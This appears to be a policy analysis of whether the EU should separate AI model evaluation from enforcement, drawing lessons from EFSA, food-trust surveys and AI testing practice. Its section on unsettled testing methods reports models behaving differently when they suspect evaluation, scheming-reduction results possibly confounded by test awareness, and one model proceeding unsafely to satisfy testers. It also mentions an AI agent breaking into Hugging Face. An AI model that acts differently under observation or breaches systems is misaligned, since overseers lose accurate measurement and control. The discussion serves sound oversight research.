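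The Commission might instead restrict or recall the model, which Article 93 allows where "necessary and appropriate". As written, the Act is much less clearly precautionary about restricting a model than about investigating one. The Commission could argue that "necessary and appropriate" permits precaution, since the EU courts treat the precautionary principle as a general principle that covers public health and safety. But Articles 90 to 93 do not mention the principle, and no court has yet ruled on the point.

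The Act's wording would also matter if the EU moved evaluations to a separate agency. Scientists can largely determine whether a concern is "substantiated", but judging whether it is "serious" also involves deciding how much risk the public should accept. An agency that concluded a concern was both "serious" and "substantiated" would come close to making the regulatory decision itself, as EFSA did with titanium dioxide.

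## Has separation earned public trust?

The Commission proposed a separate food agency in 2000 largely to restore confidence after the BSE crisis. By 2025 about seven in ten EU citizens trusted EU institutions to inform them about food risks. That is a good result for the food safety system, but there is little evidence that the separation produced it.

### Who Europeans trust about food

Most of the evidence comes from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. EFSA commissioned rounds on food safety in 2019, 2022 and 2025. Each time, interviewers asked between 26,000 and 28,000 people, mostly face to face, how far they trusted various sources of information on food risks. The figures below come from EFSA's reports *Europeans on today's food issues* (2019) and *Food safety in the EU* (2022 and 2025).

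| Share who trust the source | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 82% | 82% if publicly funded, 63% if privately funded | 84% if publicly funded, 66% if privately funded |
| Farmers | 69% | 74% | 82% |
| National authorities | 60% | 66% | 70% |
| EU institutions | 58% | 66% | 69% |
| Food industry | 36% | 45% | 49% |

Trust in EU institutions rose by 11 points in six years, but trust in the food industry rose by 13, and EFSA's independence can't explain the second increase. Much of the rise in both probably reflects a calmer public mood about food, although trust in journalists rose by only two points.

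EFSA is not on the list of sources, so respondents could rate it only as part of "EU institutions", a category that also includes the Commission. The 2010 Eurobarometer came closer to a useful comparison, with 64% trusting national and European food safety agencies and 57% trusting EU institutions. The seven-point gap may show that people prefer agencies, but the first group also included national agencies, some of which make regulatory decisions.

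These surveys don't allow a comparison with the BSE years, because the earliest one that EFSA builds on dates from 2005, two years after EFSA took over from the Commission's committees. FoodNavigator's *Consumers concerned about food safety* (2006) reports that about 40% of Europeans at that time thought the food they ate could damage their health, and that Europeans disagreed about how food safety had changed over the previous decade.

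One survey question does address the main grievance of the BSE years, that the authorities had put industry first. FoodNavigator's *European consumers deliver verdict on food risks* (2010) reports that in 2010, 46% of respondents agreed that public authorities in the EU cared more about citizens' health than about producers' profits, up seven points since 2005, while 42% disagreed. Seven years after EFSA started work, Europeans were still almost evenly divided on the point the reform was supposed to settle.

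Confidence can also recover without the EU's kind of separation. Britain responded to BSE by creating the Food Standards Agency, which opened in 2000 and has both assessment and management tasks. *When it comes to food, Europeans show high trust in fruit* describes a six-country study in which British respondents had the most confidence in their food, and attributes this to the measures taken after BSE. The same respondents were more sceptical about the authorities, so a government can evidently restore trust in food without restoring trust in the regulator.

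### How many people know about the separation

Separation can reassure people directly only if they know about it. In 2019, one in five people knew that the EU has a separate institution for scientific advice on food safety (Whitworth 2019, *Most Europeans react to food risk information*). EFSA's figure was 61% in 2022 and 68% in 2025.

Awareness almost certainly did not triple in three years. EFSA's 2022 report does not include this question in its list of those comparable with 2019. In the 2025 survey, interviewers read out the statement and asked whether people agreed, so someone who had never heard of EFSA could guess correctly. Geoffrey Podger, EFSA's first executive director, doubted even the figure of one in five. He wrote in *Geoffrey Podger talks tapping the Eurobarometer* that people tend to give the answer they think the interviewer expects. The statement also covers only half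 of the arrangement, since it leaves out who makes the decisions.

In the 2025 results, 79% of people who trusted EU institutions on food risks agreed that a separate scientific institution exists, compared with 49% of those who did not trust them. This is weak evidence that knowing about the separation increases trust, because the gap was about as large for other statements. The two groups also differed on whether there are regulations to make sure food is safe (88% against 62%) and whether EU and national authorities work together (82% against 50%). The most likely explanation is that people who trust the EU will agree with most favourable statements about it.

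Differences between countries support the same conclusion. In Malta, 83% agreed that the separate institution exists, one of the highest shares in the EU, yet trust in EU institutions there fell by eight points between 2022 and 2025. Trust also varied with people's finances. Across the EU, 73% of people who almost never struggle to pay their bills trusted EU institutions on food, compared with 52% of those who struggle most of the time, a gap that reorganising scientific advice would not close.

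EFSA is better judged by whether people believe its advice is independent. In 2010, 47% agreed that scientific advice on food risks is independent of commercial or political interests, and 41% disagreed. Whitworth reports that only about a fifth agreed in 2019. Part of this fall may come from a change in how interviewers asked the question, since trust in EU institutions hardly changed over the same period. EFSA did not include this statement among the four it tested in 2025, so its latest survey does not show whether the public thinks it has achieved its main purpose.

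### What makes people trust a regulator

A proper test of whether separation increases trust would be an experiment in which everyone sees the same scientific opinion and decision, but a random half are told that one body produced both and the rest are told that two separate bodies did. Researchers would then compare how much each group trusted the result. There appears to be no such study of EFSA or ECHA. The existing research covers other factors that could affect trust.

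Independence from industry matters to people. In the 2025 Eurobarometer, trust in publicly funded scientists was 18 points higher than trust in privately funded ones. This supports strict rules on conflicts of interest more than it supports a separate agency, because scientists inside the Commission are publicly funded too.

Among people who distrust EU institutions on food, 63% trusted scientists at universities and publicly funded research organisations, while only 33% trusted national authorities. This is the best evidence for giving scientists their own voice, because it suggests that a scientific body might reach people whom the Commission cannot. An EU agency might not benefit, however, since sceptics may see it as another EU institution. Podger adds that public confidence in scientists helps less than it seems to, because a controversy such as the one over GM food usually has scientists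 on both sides.

Admitting uncertainty seems to do little damage to public trust. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Some participants saw a figure, such as the number of unemployed, with a numerical range around it. The range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. Random assignment allowed the experiments to show cause and effect. But a statistic about unemployment is much less contentious than an opinion that could lead to a ban.

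People's existing views can matter much more. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, showed 1,500 American adults profiles of fictional scientists with excellent credentials. They randomly varied whether a scientist rated a risk, such as climate change or nuclear waste, as high or low. Participants were far more willing to accept the scientist as an expert when the conclusion fit their cultural values.

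Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) found something similar in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, using three sets of British data on GM food. They tested whether people accept GM food because they trust its regulators, or trust the regulators because they already accept the food. The second explanation fitted better, though surveys, unlike experiments, can't prove which came first. If the second explanation is right, a regulator's structure will do little to win over people who dislike its conclusions.

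### A million signatures against glyphosate

Both EFSA and ECHA's risk assessment committee declined to call the weedkiller glyphosate a carcinogen, but many people rejected their conclusion. In October 2017, after both had reported, campaigners submitted a European Citizens' Initiative on glyphosate with more than a million signatures. Such an initiative is a formal request for EU legislation, and the Commission must answer it if at least a million citizens from enough member states sign.

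The organisers wanted the EU to ban glyphosate, set compulsory targets for reducing pesticide use, and base approvals only on published studies commissioned by public authorities instead of the pesticide industry. The third demand was an attack on EFSA's evidence. EFSA had been legally separate from the Commission for 15 years, but that did not resolve the complaint, because the companies still paid for the studies and EFSA kept many of them confidential.

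The initiative shows that a separate agency can itself become a target of distrust, as the Commission's committees had been during the BSE crisis. The signatures do not measure public opinion, however, because a million people are only about 0.2% of the EU's population, the signers were self-selected, and many may have cared only about the ban.

The Commission refused the ban but promised to make the assessments more transparent, which led to the 2019 transparency law. The law opened companies' studies to the public and, EUbusiness reported, gave member states, Parliament and civil society a part in running EFSA. So the EU responded to distrust of a separate agency with more openness and outside involvement, and did not try to separate it further.

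Trust in EU institutions on food risks was higher in 2022, a year after the law took effect, than in 2019. The law may have contributed, but few people are likely to have looked up a toxicity study on EFSA's website, and other events in those years, including the pandemic, may also have affected trust. Trust in farmers and food companies rose too, although the law did not make them more open about their own work.

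### Trust in AI companies and AI regulators

Europeans already have a low opinion of the companies the AI Office regulates. According to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026), people trust the makers of AI even less than they trust the technology itself. Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026) reported in December that most people in six EU countries do not trust large technology companies with their data. The EU is meanwhile considering a change that would write into law the argument Meta already uses for training its AI on Europeans' public posts.

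*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, seven of them in the EU. A majority in every country wanted an independent authority for generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. The fieldwork took place in 2024 and 2025, before this year's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

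Supporters of a new EU agency can cite this result, but it is weaker evidence for separating assessment from decisions. Respondents endorsed a single authority that would both "monitor and regulate". "Independent" could mean independent of the companies, of politicians or of both. The question was about creating an authority, so the answers don't show whether people trust the Commission, which already does the work.

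The nearest figure for the Commission is for trust in general. In the standard Eurobarometer of spring 2025, about half of EU citizens said they trusted the Commission, compared with the 69% who trusted EU institutions on food. The questions were worded differently, and people who trust the Commission in general might still doubt its ability to evaluate an AI model.

Many Europeans have not made up their minds about AI. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports that between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or "don't know" when asked about AI's merits. In continental Europe, 35% thought AI was already harming society, compared with 50% in the United States. If people trust a regulator because they agree with its conclusions, the AI Office has an advantage that EFSA lacked with GM food, because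 fewer people have fixed views that its conclusions could contradict, though this may change.

### Can a panel that few people see produce trust?

The AI Office's Scientific Panel can still help build public trust even if most people never hear of it. In the 2025 food survey, the most common reason for ignoring information about food safety, given by 41%, was that people took it for granted that the food on sale is safe. People can assume this without knowing who sits on EFSA's panels. Doctors and consumer organisations are also among the sources that Europeans trust most on food, so an expert body can gain public trust indirectly by convincing people who follow its work and whom others listen to.

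Outsiders need published work to examine. Critics and supporters of EFSA's opinion on bisphenol A could both go through its calculation, and Germany's risk assessment institute could publish a rival one. For the Scientific Panel, outsiders so far have only the members' CVs and declarations of interest, and the Commission's account of the November meeting. The panel is only six months old, so a short public record is to be expected, but the exceptions to the Commission's duty to publish could keep it short.

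The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that institutions should aim to be trustworthy and give people the means to judge whether they are. Secrecy makes that judgment harder, so it matters even when the public feels confident. As officials learned from BSE, a captured regulator can be popular for years if nothing visibly goes wrong. By O'Neill's standard, a published finding that embarrasses the Commission would be better evidence of the panel's independence than a high score in an opinion poll.

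Podger thought the next food crisis would be the real test of the food surveys. EFSA had years to build a reputation before its hardest cases, but the Scientific Panel had existed for less than two months when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. Most Europeans don't yet know the panel exists, and it is already advising on that case.

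## How does AI differ from food and chemicals in ways that change the answer?

A company needs no permission to release a general-purpose AI model in the EU, but it cannot sell a new food additive there until the Commission has put the additive on a list of authorised substances. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1331/2008* (2008) sets out this procedure, which requires the Commission to ask EFSA for an opinion first.

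### Approval before sale

Much of EFSA's influence comes from the approval requirement, because doubt alone is enough to keep a new additive off the market. An AI model can be released despite such doubt, so if the EU separated risk assessment from regulatory decisions without also requiring approval, the assessment body would be weaker than EFSA, however independent its scientists were.

Some researchers have proposed an approval requirement for AI, usually modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Safe before sale* (December 2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, drew on interviews with 20 experts to compare AI models with the riskiest class of medical devices. It found the models at least as complex as the devices, and more novel. It recommended requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they can sell it. It also found the comparison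 limited, because the FDA tests a device for a narrow purpose and a general-purpose model doesn't have one.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more doubtful in early 2024, after bringing together experts on the FDA and on AI policy. It called "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. Testers can check whether an AI application, such as a diagnostic tool, works and is safe, but it may be impossible to list every harm the underlying model could cause. For underlying models, AI Now suggested looking at how financial regulators treat systemic risk.

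Yet AI Now agreed that regulators potentially have the most control before they approve a product for sale, because that is when companies have the most reason to cooperate. It found that the FDA has a much weaker record of acting once a product is on sale. AI companies at the time faced no comparable approval requirement.

The European Commission can now evaluate AI models before release and restrict access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), although lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act covers models still in testing. But the Commission still has to justify restricting a model.

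The FDA analogy does not support separation. The FDA both assesses drugs and decides whether to approve them, so an "FDA for AI" would look more like the current AI Office with stronger powers than like EFSA.

### An assessment that has to stand up as evidence

Because the AI Office mostly acts after release, its evaluation of a model may become the main evidence for a recall or a fine. The European Commission's rules of July 2026 let the provider challenge that evidence in several ways. It can object that an outside evaluator is not independent. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's file without redactions, except for internal papers, if they agree to keep what they read confidential. The provider can then send up to 50 pages of observations, plus annexes.

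The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a maximum of about ten years. Evaluators may therefore have to defend a test of a model that the company withdrew long ago, so they will need to keep the prompts, the logs and a record of the exact version they tested.

This is a good reason to separate evaluators from the officials who build the case. An evaluator who works alongside them may start looking for proof of an infringement instead of finding out what the model does. Reformers of forensic science make the same argument for taking crime laboratories out of police departments.

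But investigators also need quick answers. If a provider replies that a dangerous result came from a faulty test set-up, someone has to rerun the test, perhaps within days. EFSA rarely has to work like this. Requiring evaluators to write up their results before the case team sees them would remove much of the bias, and the AI Office could do this while remaining part of the Commission.

### Nine months for an opinion, ten weeks between models

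Food law gives EFSA nine months to deliver its opinion on an additive, or longer if it needs more data from the company. The Commission then has another nine months to submit a draft to national officials.

AI companies release models much faster. Anthropic launched its strongest public model in June 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). New versions followed in September (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026) and November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Also in November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared one day before Google released its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The table shows what would happen if food law's time limits applied to the June model.

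| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, and the assessor starts work |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic publishes the system card for Fable 5.1 |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI publishes the system card for GPT-6.2 |
| 18 November 2026 | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |
| 9 March 2027 | The opinion on Fable 5 is due |
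| 9 December 2027 | The Commission's draft measure is due |

Not every AI release needs a full assessment. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, scored only one point more than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's general index. Under food law, the Commission can already change the conditions for an authorised additive without consulting EFSA if the change is unlikely to affect health.

Deciding which AI releases are minor would be harder, because a general score is a poor guide to any one dangerous ability. New information can also change the assessment of models already in use. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a model's own behaviour from very low to low. It did so because of incidents that companies had disclosed over the summer, not because of a test score.

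AI models are released too quickly for EFSA's procedure, but a separate assessor is still possible. METR, which is independent of Anthropic, tested Fable 5.1 in time for Anthropic to report the result in the system card. The nine-month limits suit a procedure in which one institution finishes its work before passing a file to the next. A separate AI assessor would need continuous access to models and the right to start work without waiting for a mandate.

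### Testing methods that are still unsettled

Toxicologists have agreed on how to do many of their tests. The OECD's guideline for cancer studies in rodents, for example, sets a minimum of three doses and 50 animals of each sex in every group. Rules on good laboratory practice cover record-keeping. Experts can still disagree about what a study means, as they did over glyphosate, but they can usually agree on whether the laboratory did it properly.

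AI evaluators have no comparable standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests vary widely in rigour and that small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the results. Evaluators may also give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or worse tools than its later users will have. Most tests measure only what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who uses it, just as the risk from mercury in fish depends on who eats the fish.

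Unlike a chemical, an AI model may recognise that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark produced partly by UK government researchers, notes that this could distort results in either direction. A model might behave well because it suspects a test, or badly because it thinks a simulation has no consequences.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested how safely AI models control a simulated robot. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks when it suspected a test and in 39% when it did not. If it suspected half of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator would measure an unsafe rate of 31.5%, but the rate would be 39% for users whose tasks it never suspected of being tests.

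That calculation assumes that the suspicion causes the better behaviour. The most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests, and a model might refuse those anyway. The researchers found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one case a model wrote that it was probably in a simulation and that the right answer might be to refuse, then went ahead because it guessed the testers wanted it to.

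Experiments that change a model's written reasoning have also produced conflicting results, according to the overview in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that evaluators should narrow their safety claims whenever they have documented that a model behaves differently when tested, even if they can't explain why. In one example it gives, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme. The models then acted covertly less often, but they had also become more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

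Independent assessment is more valuable for AI because the test methods are unsettled. An official who dislikes an AI test result can usually find a respectable reason to prefer another test, whereas one who dislikes a toxicology result has to explain why a standard study should be discounted. This is the difference between AI and food that best supports having a separate assessor.

Somebody also has to develop the standards. AI Now credits the FDA with creating much of the expertise on how to test drugs, because companies had to produce evidence to get approval. The AI Office is now trying to develop similar expertise for AI while also enforcing the law. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a January workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. The workshop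 covers basic questions, such as how long evaluators should stay, what they should see and who should judge whether they are qualified.

A separate assessor's reports on AI would need a lot of explaining. A risk manager can use a tolerable daily intake without talking to the toxicologists who set it, but a score on a hacking test means little to someone who does not know what tools the model had and how many attempts it made. The Red Book's argument for regular contact between assessors and managers is therefore stronger for AI than for most chemicals.

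### The provider holds the model

Any laboratory can buy titanium dioxide and feed it to rats, but outsiders can examine a closed AI model only as far as its developer allows, because only the developer holds the weights.

Anthropic's latest model shows how much that can matter. *SayDo* found no sign in the summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning that the model suspected a test. Anthropic examined the same underlying model, which it also offers as Mythos 5.2, with tools that can partly read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of its own tests, it found that awareness of being tested had shaped something the model did. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, as a blogger writing as cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. *SayDo* and Anthropic used different tests, so their results don't contradict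 each other, but the outside researchers could not have made Anthropic's measurement. Anthropic also gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, cheema complains, and outsiders cannot make that estimate themselves.

Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that evaluators who see only a model's outputs miss some of the risks. The AI Act lets the Commission demand more access than this and set a deadline for it, and the provider may not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. Outside experts can use this access only when the Commission appoints them to act on its behalf.

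A separate body without such powers would have to ask the Commission for help with every case, as the Scientific Panel does now. It could reach its own conclusions but would depend on the Commission for what it could investigate. Legislators could avoid this by giving the new body its own right of access. An EU agency can hold such powers, since ECHA can demand missing studies from chemical companies. Martino Lena notes that the Hungarian government has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside AI companies. The need for access is therefore a strong argument against a purely advisory body, but not against an agency with its own legal powers.

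### Findings too dangerous to publish

Because EFSA publishes its evidence and opinions, anyone can see when the Commission departs from the science. An AI evaluator can't always be so open, since the details of a test could help people misuse a model.

Anthropic's two versions of its latest model illustrate the danger. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology. Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards, and only organisations Anthropic has vetted can use it. A published report that explained how to disable Fable's safeguards would give everyone something close to Mythos.

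However, evaluators can often publish their conclusion without the method. In its September system card, Anthropic judged that its model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Neither statement helps anyone build a weapon, and a public body could publish the same kind of judgment. But if evaluators find a way around a model's safeguards, for example, even announcing that it exists could prompt people to look for it before the company fixes it.

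The European Commission already has procedures for handling secrets when it considers a fine. It can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and to describe what it has redacted. It can also disclose information over the company's objections if there is an overriding interest in doing so.

Separation is useful in food law partly because outsiders can check the evidence. Where the evidence about AI is secret, they have to trust whoever has seen it. They still have more reason to trust an assessor who does not also have to defend the Commission's decision, but that assessor would need the right to publish its conclusions without the Commission's consent.

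### The cost of dividing a small staff

In June 2026 the AI Office's safety unit had just over 40 people. The Office's contracts for technical help cover five kinds of risk, so the unit had about eight people for each. If the EU moved the unit to a new agency but left ten people behind to interpret the agency's findings for the Commission, the agency would have about six people for each kind of risk, and some of them would have to run the new organisation.

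Even with a separate agency assessing risk, the Commission would need its own scientists to meet the *Pfizer* test if it disagreed with the agency, and staff who could tell a provider whether a proposed safeguard was good enough.

Hiring more people is difficult because few have done this work. Ziosi and colleagues write that the ability to evaluate advanced models rigorously is concentrated in a handful of well-resourced organisations. Under the July 2026 rules, the Commission must consider whether an outside expert has had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months, which narrows the field further. Some evaluators' past work is also confidential, and the AI Office is asking experts how to take such work into account when judging evaluators' qualifications.

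This is the strongest practical argument against creating an agency now, but it depends on staff numbers, which the EU can change. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in 2023 that Britain's aviation regulator had more than 1,000 staff and its nuclear regulator about 700, and argued that an EU agency for AI should have far more money than either. If the EU employed several hundred evaluators, it could leave 30 or 40 of them in the Commission without weakening the agency much.

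The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends compulsory industry fees so that the regulator has enough money to be independent. But the AI Now Institute warns that fees can make a regulator less independent, citing the FDA, which has to account for its budget to the companies whose products it reviews.

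## Which arrangements could the EU choose?

The EU could protect the AI Office's scientists from the people who make the decisions in several ways. It could create a separate agency, set rules to separate the two groups inside the Commission, strengthen the Scientific Panel, rely on testing institutes that have no regulatory powers, or move both assessment and enforcement to an independent regulator.

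### A firewall inside the AI Office

The AI Office already has separate units for safety and compliance. To create a firewall between them, the Commission would need rules on how they work together. The safety unit would finish and sign its findings before the compliance unit saw them. Officials working on a case could ask questions about the findings but not request changes, and the Office would publish everything that is safe to publish. Someone with scientific standing would have to defend these rules. An obvious choice is the lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose appointment the Commission mentioned in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*.

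The best argument for a firewall is that it would require very little change. The Commission could introduce one by internal decision within weeks. The 40 or so safety staff would stay together, keep their legal access to models, and be available to rerun a disputed test. The Red Book committee recommended a similar arrangement for American agencies in 1983.

CERRE, a Brussels think tank, proposes a related reform in *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025). The Commission would assign legislation, enforcement, evaluation and industrial strategy to separate teams. This would separate the staff who promote European AI from those who enforce the rules on it. It would not necessarily separate model testers from case officers, because both work on enforcement. Zenner and Koomen (2026) point out in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* that CERRE's members include several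 large technology companies that the Commission regulates.

The main objection is that whoever sets up a firewall can take it down. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had long kept much of its science in an Office of Research and Development, apart from the offices that write rules on air, water and chemicals. The research office's IRIS programme estimated how toxic individual chemicals are, and manufacturers had complained about its results for years. In 2025 the agency's new leadership moved to close the research office, which had about 1,500 staff. It offered some of the scientists jobs in the office that reviews new chemicals, and planned a smaller science office under the EPA's administrator, a political appointee. The leadership, which did not need Congress to pass a law for any of these changes, argued that they would bring science closer to rulemaking.

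The EU has a sturdier model of its own in the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF). OLAF is part of the Commission, but an EU regulation forbids its director-general to take instructions from anyone about an investigation. The director-general serves a single seven-year term and can take the Commission to court over a measure that threatens the office's independence. The Commission cannot withdraw these guarantees alone, because Parliament and the Council wrote them into law. OLAF investigates and makes recommendations, and other authorities decide what to do about them.

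A safety unit with OLAF's guarantees would be much harder to dismantle than the EPA's research office. But Parliament and the Council would have to legislate, which would take longer than an internal Commission decision. The Commission could sensibly start with an internal decision and ask for the legal guarantees later.

### A Scientific Panel with its own staff

The Scientific Panel depends on the AI Office for part of its secretariat and for any confidential evidence. A stronger panel would have its own staff and publish its opinions and alerts itself. If the Commission departed from an opinion, it would have to publish its reasons by a fixed date. The *Pfizer* judgment created a duty to explain such departures, and this requirement would give that duty some effect even when nobody sued.

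The EU has a body like this for climate policy. The European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change has 15 members, and its secretariat is in the European Environment Agency in Copenhagen rather than in the Commission. In 2023 the board advised the EU to cut emissions by 90 to 95% by 2040, compared with 1990. In 2025 it advised against counting foreign carbon credits towards the target. The Commission proposed 90%, with credits for up to three percentage points of the cut, and the governments and Parliament raised that to five. The board could not stop them, but anyone could see where the politicians had departed from its advice. (The advice on credits was itself partly a policy judgment, so the board did not keep strictly to science either.)

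Britain has a precedent for the duty to explain. If ministers set a national emissions limit that differs from the one the Climate Change Committee recommended, the law requires them to publish their reasons.

An existing EU body outside the Commission could host the AI panel's secretariat. Zenner and Koomen report that the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has offered to host one for a forum of digital regulators. The Commission set up the panel through an implementing regulation and could change most of the panel's rules with another, after a vote by national officials. The exception is access to evidence. The AI Act itself puts the Commission in charge of that access, so only Parliament and the Council could give the panel its own right to it.

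The strongest argument for this design is that the panel already exists and includes scientists whom both companies and governments take seriously. Its weakness is the panel's limited capacity. The members have other jobs, and a secretariat of 15 or 20 people could check the AI Office's tests but not run a full set of its own. If the Office never evaluated a model, the panel would have little to review.

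### A separate assessment agency

An agency modelled on EFSA would take over the safety unit's work, and the Commission would keep the power to give orders, recall models and impose fines. The agency would still depend on the Commission unless it had its own rights to start evaluations, examine models and publish its conclusions.

Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, compare three ways to organise AI regulation at EU level: inside the Commission, in an agency, or in a hybrid of the two. They prefer the hybrid, in which a Commission department works with one or more agencies that are partly independent of it. They expect this to balance the strengths and weaknesses of the other two. But they cite research showing that most EU agencies keep strong ties to a "parent" department in the Commission, so a new AI agency might not be as independent as its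 legal form suggests.

Germany's expert commission on competition law proposed a similar division of labour in 2019, with an EU agency that would gather and analyse information about digital markets but explicitly have no enforcement powers. Zenner and Koomen object that this would not have helped, because the EU's trouble with large platforms is that it cannot act, not that it lacks information.

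Their objection applies better to the delayed Google fines than to AI, because the AI Office does lack information about what advanced models can do and how companies test them. An agency that only produced good evidence would supply needed information, but it could not make the Commission use it.

Zenner and Koomen also describe a proposal that reverses EFSA's arrangement. The Robert Schuman Foundation, a French think tank, would leave competition investigations with the Commission and give some decisions, such as those on difficult mergers, to an independent authority. For AI, this would leave the evidence with the politicians and give the decision to an independent authority. It would address delays like those to the Google fines, but it would not protect a scientist whose findings the Commission dislikes. Zenner and Koomen think the competition proposal would require a change to the EU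 treaties.

A serious drawback of any new agency is the time it takes to set up. The Commission proposed the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in July 2021, and legislators established it in June 2024. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) forecasts that it will be fully operational about four years after that. If an AI agency proposed in 2027 took the same seven years, it would be ready in 2034. EFSA replaced the Commission's committees only a little over three years after the White Paper, but legislators were then responding to a crisis, and EFSA inherited the committees' work.

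The EU could shorten the wait by moving an existing team. Bruegel notes that ECHA started this way, when experts from the Commission's Joint Research Centre moved to Finland. The AI Office's safety unit could do the same, but the Commission would then have to replace the scientists it lost.

### Institutes that test but do not regulate

Britain has separated assessment from enforcement in another way. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models and advises the government but does not enforce rules. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that by March 2025 the institute had evaluated 16 models, some of them before release and together with its American counterpart, while the AI Office had not evaluated any.

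That difference arose partly because the AI Office gave priority to organising the Code of Practice, which had more than 1,000 participants. But the comparison supports the main argument for such institutes, that they can start work without waiting for enforcement powers. Supporters also expect companies to be more open with a tester that cannot fine them.

However, the British institute is not independent of politics. It is part of the government department for science and technology, which also promotes the AI industry. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A government can redirect an institute like this even more easily than the EPA could close its research office.

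On 8 June 2026, Germany decided to set up its own AI safety and security institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes its mandate as scientific and "purely non-regulatory". Interest groups had argued for keeping the institute clearly separate from regulators so that developers would trust it. Yet it is starting as a virtual body inside two regulators, the federal cybersecurity office (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency. Officials plan to expand it later but have not settled its permanent form. Pralle and colleagues suggest a limited company owned by the federal government, which would have more freedom to set pay.

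The EU is planning something similar. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, the European Commission promised to support the creation of an EU capacity for evaluating AI models by 2027, on the grounds that most of the leading outside evaluators are based elsewhere. This capacity would assess what models can do and how well providers' safeguards work. It must cover cybersecurity and is also supposed to give early warning of other risks, such as those from biotechnology.

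This EU capacity would be closer to enforcement than the British institute is. The Commission expects it to support the AI Office's regulatory work, though it would not certify that a model complies with the law. Under the Code of Practice, providers must also give the Office any available reports from outside evaluators. A company would therefore know that a bad result could reach the enforcer, and might be less candid. The Commission also describes the capacity as "a European choice for third-party evaluations", which suggests that providers could choose a different evaluator. If so, the EU capacity would have to compete for companies' cooperation, as METR does.

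The Euronews article *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes most of the July plan as recommendations and points out that the EU relies on negotiated access to American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. This reliance gives the Commission a conflict of interest. An official who hopes that Anthropic will let European hospitals and power companies use Mythos has a reason to be lenient when the AI Office evaluates it. The Commission could reduce that conflict by separating its negotiators from its evaluators, whichever design it chooses.

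The European Group on Ethics and the Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors recommended in a joint statement of 16 November 2026 that Europe expand its capacity to evaluate AI systems independently of "the companies and non-European actors that develop them". The abstract of the statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, also calls for better evaluation infrastructure, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The abstract does not ask for evaluators to be independent of the Commission, so supporters of all five designs could cite it.

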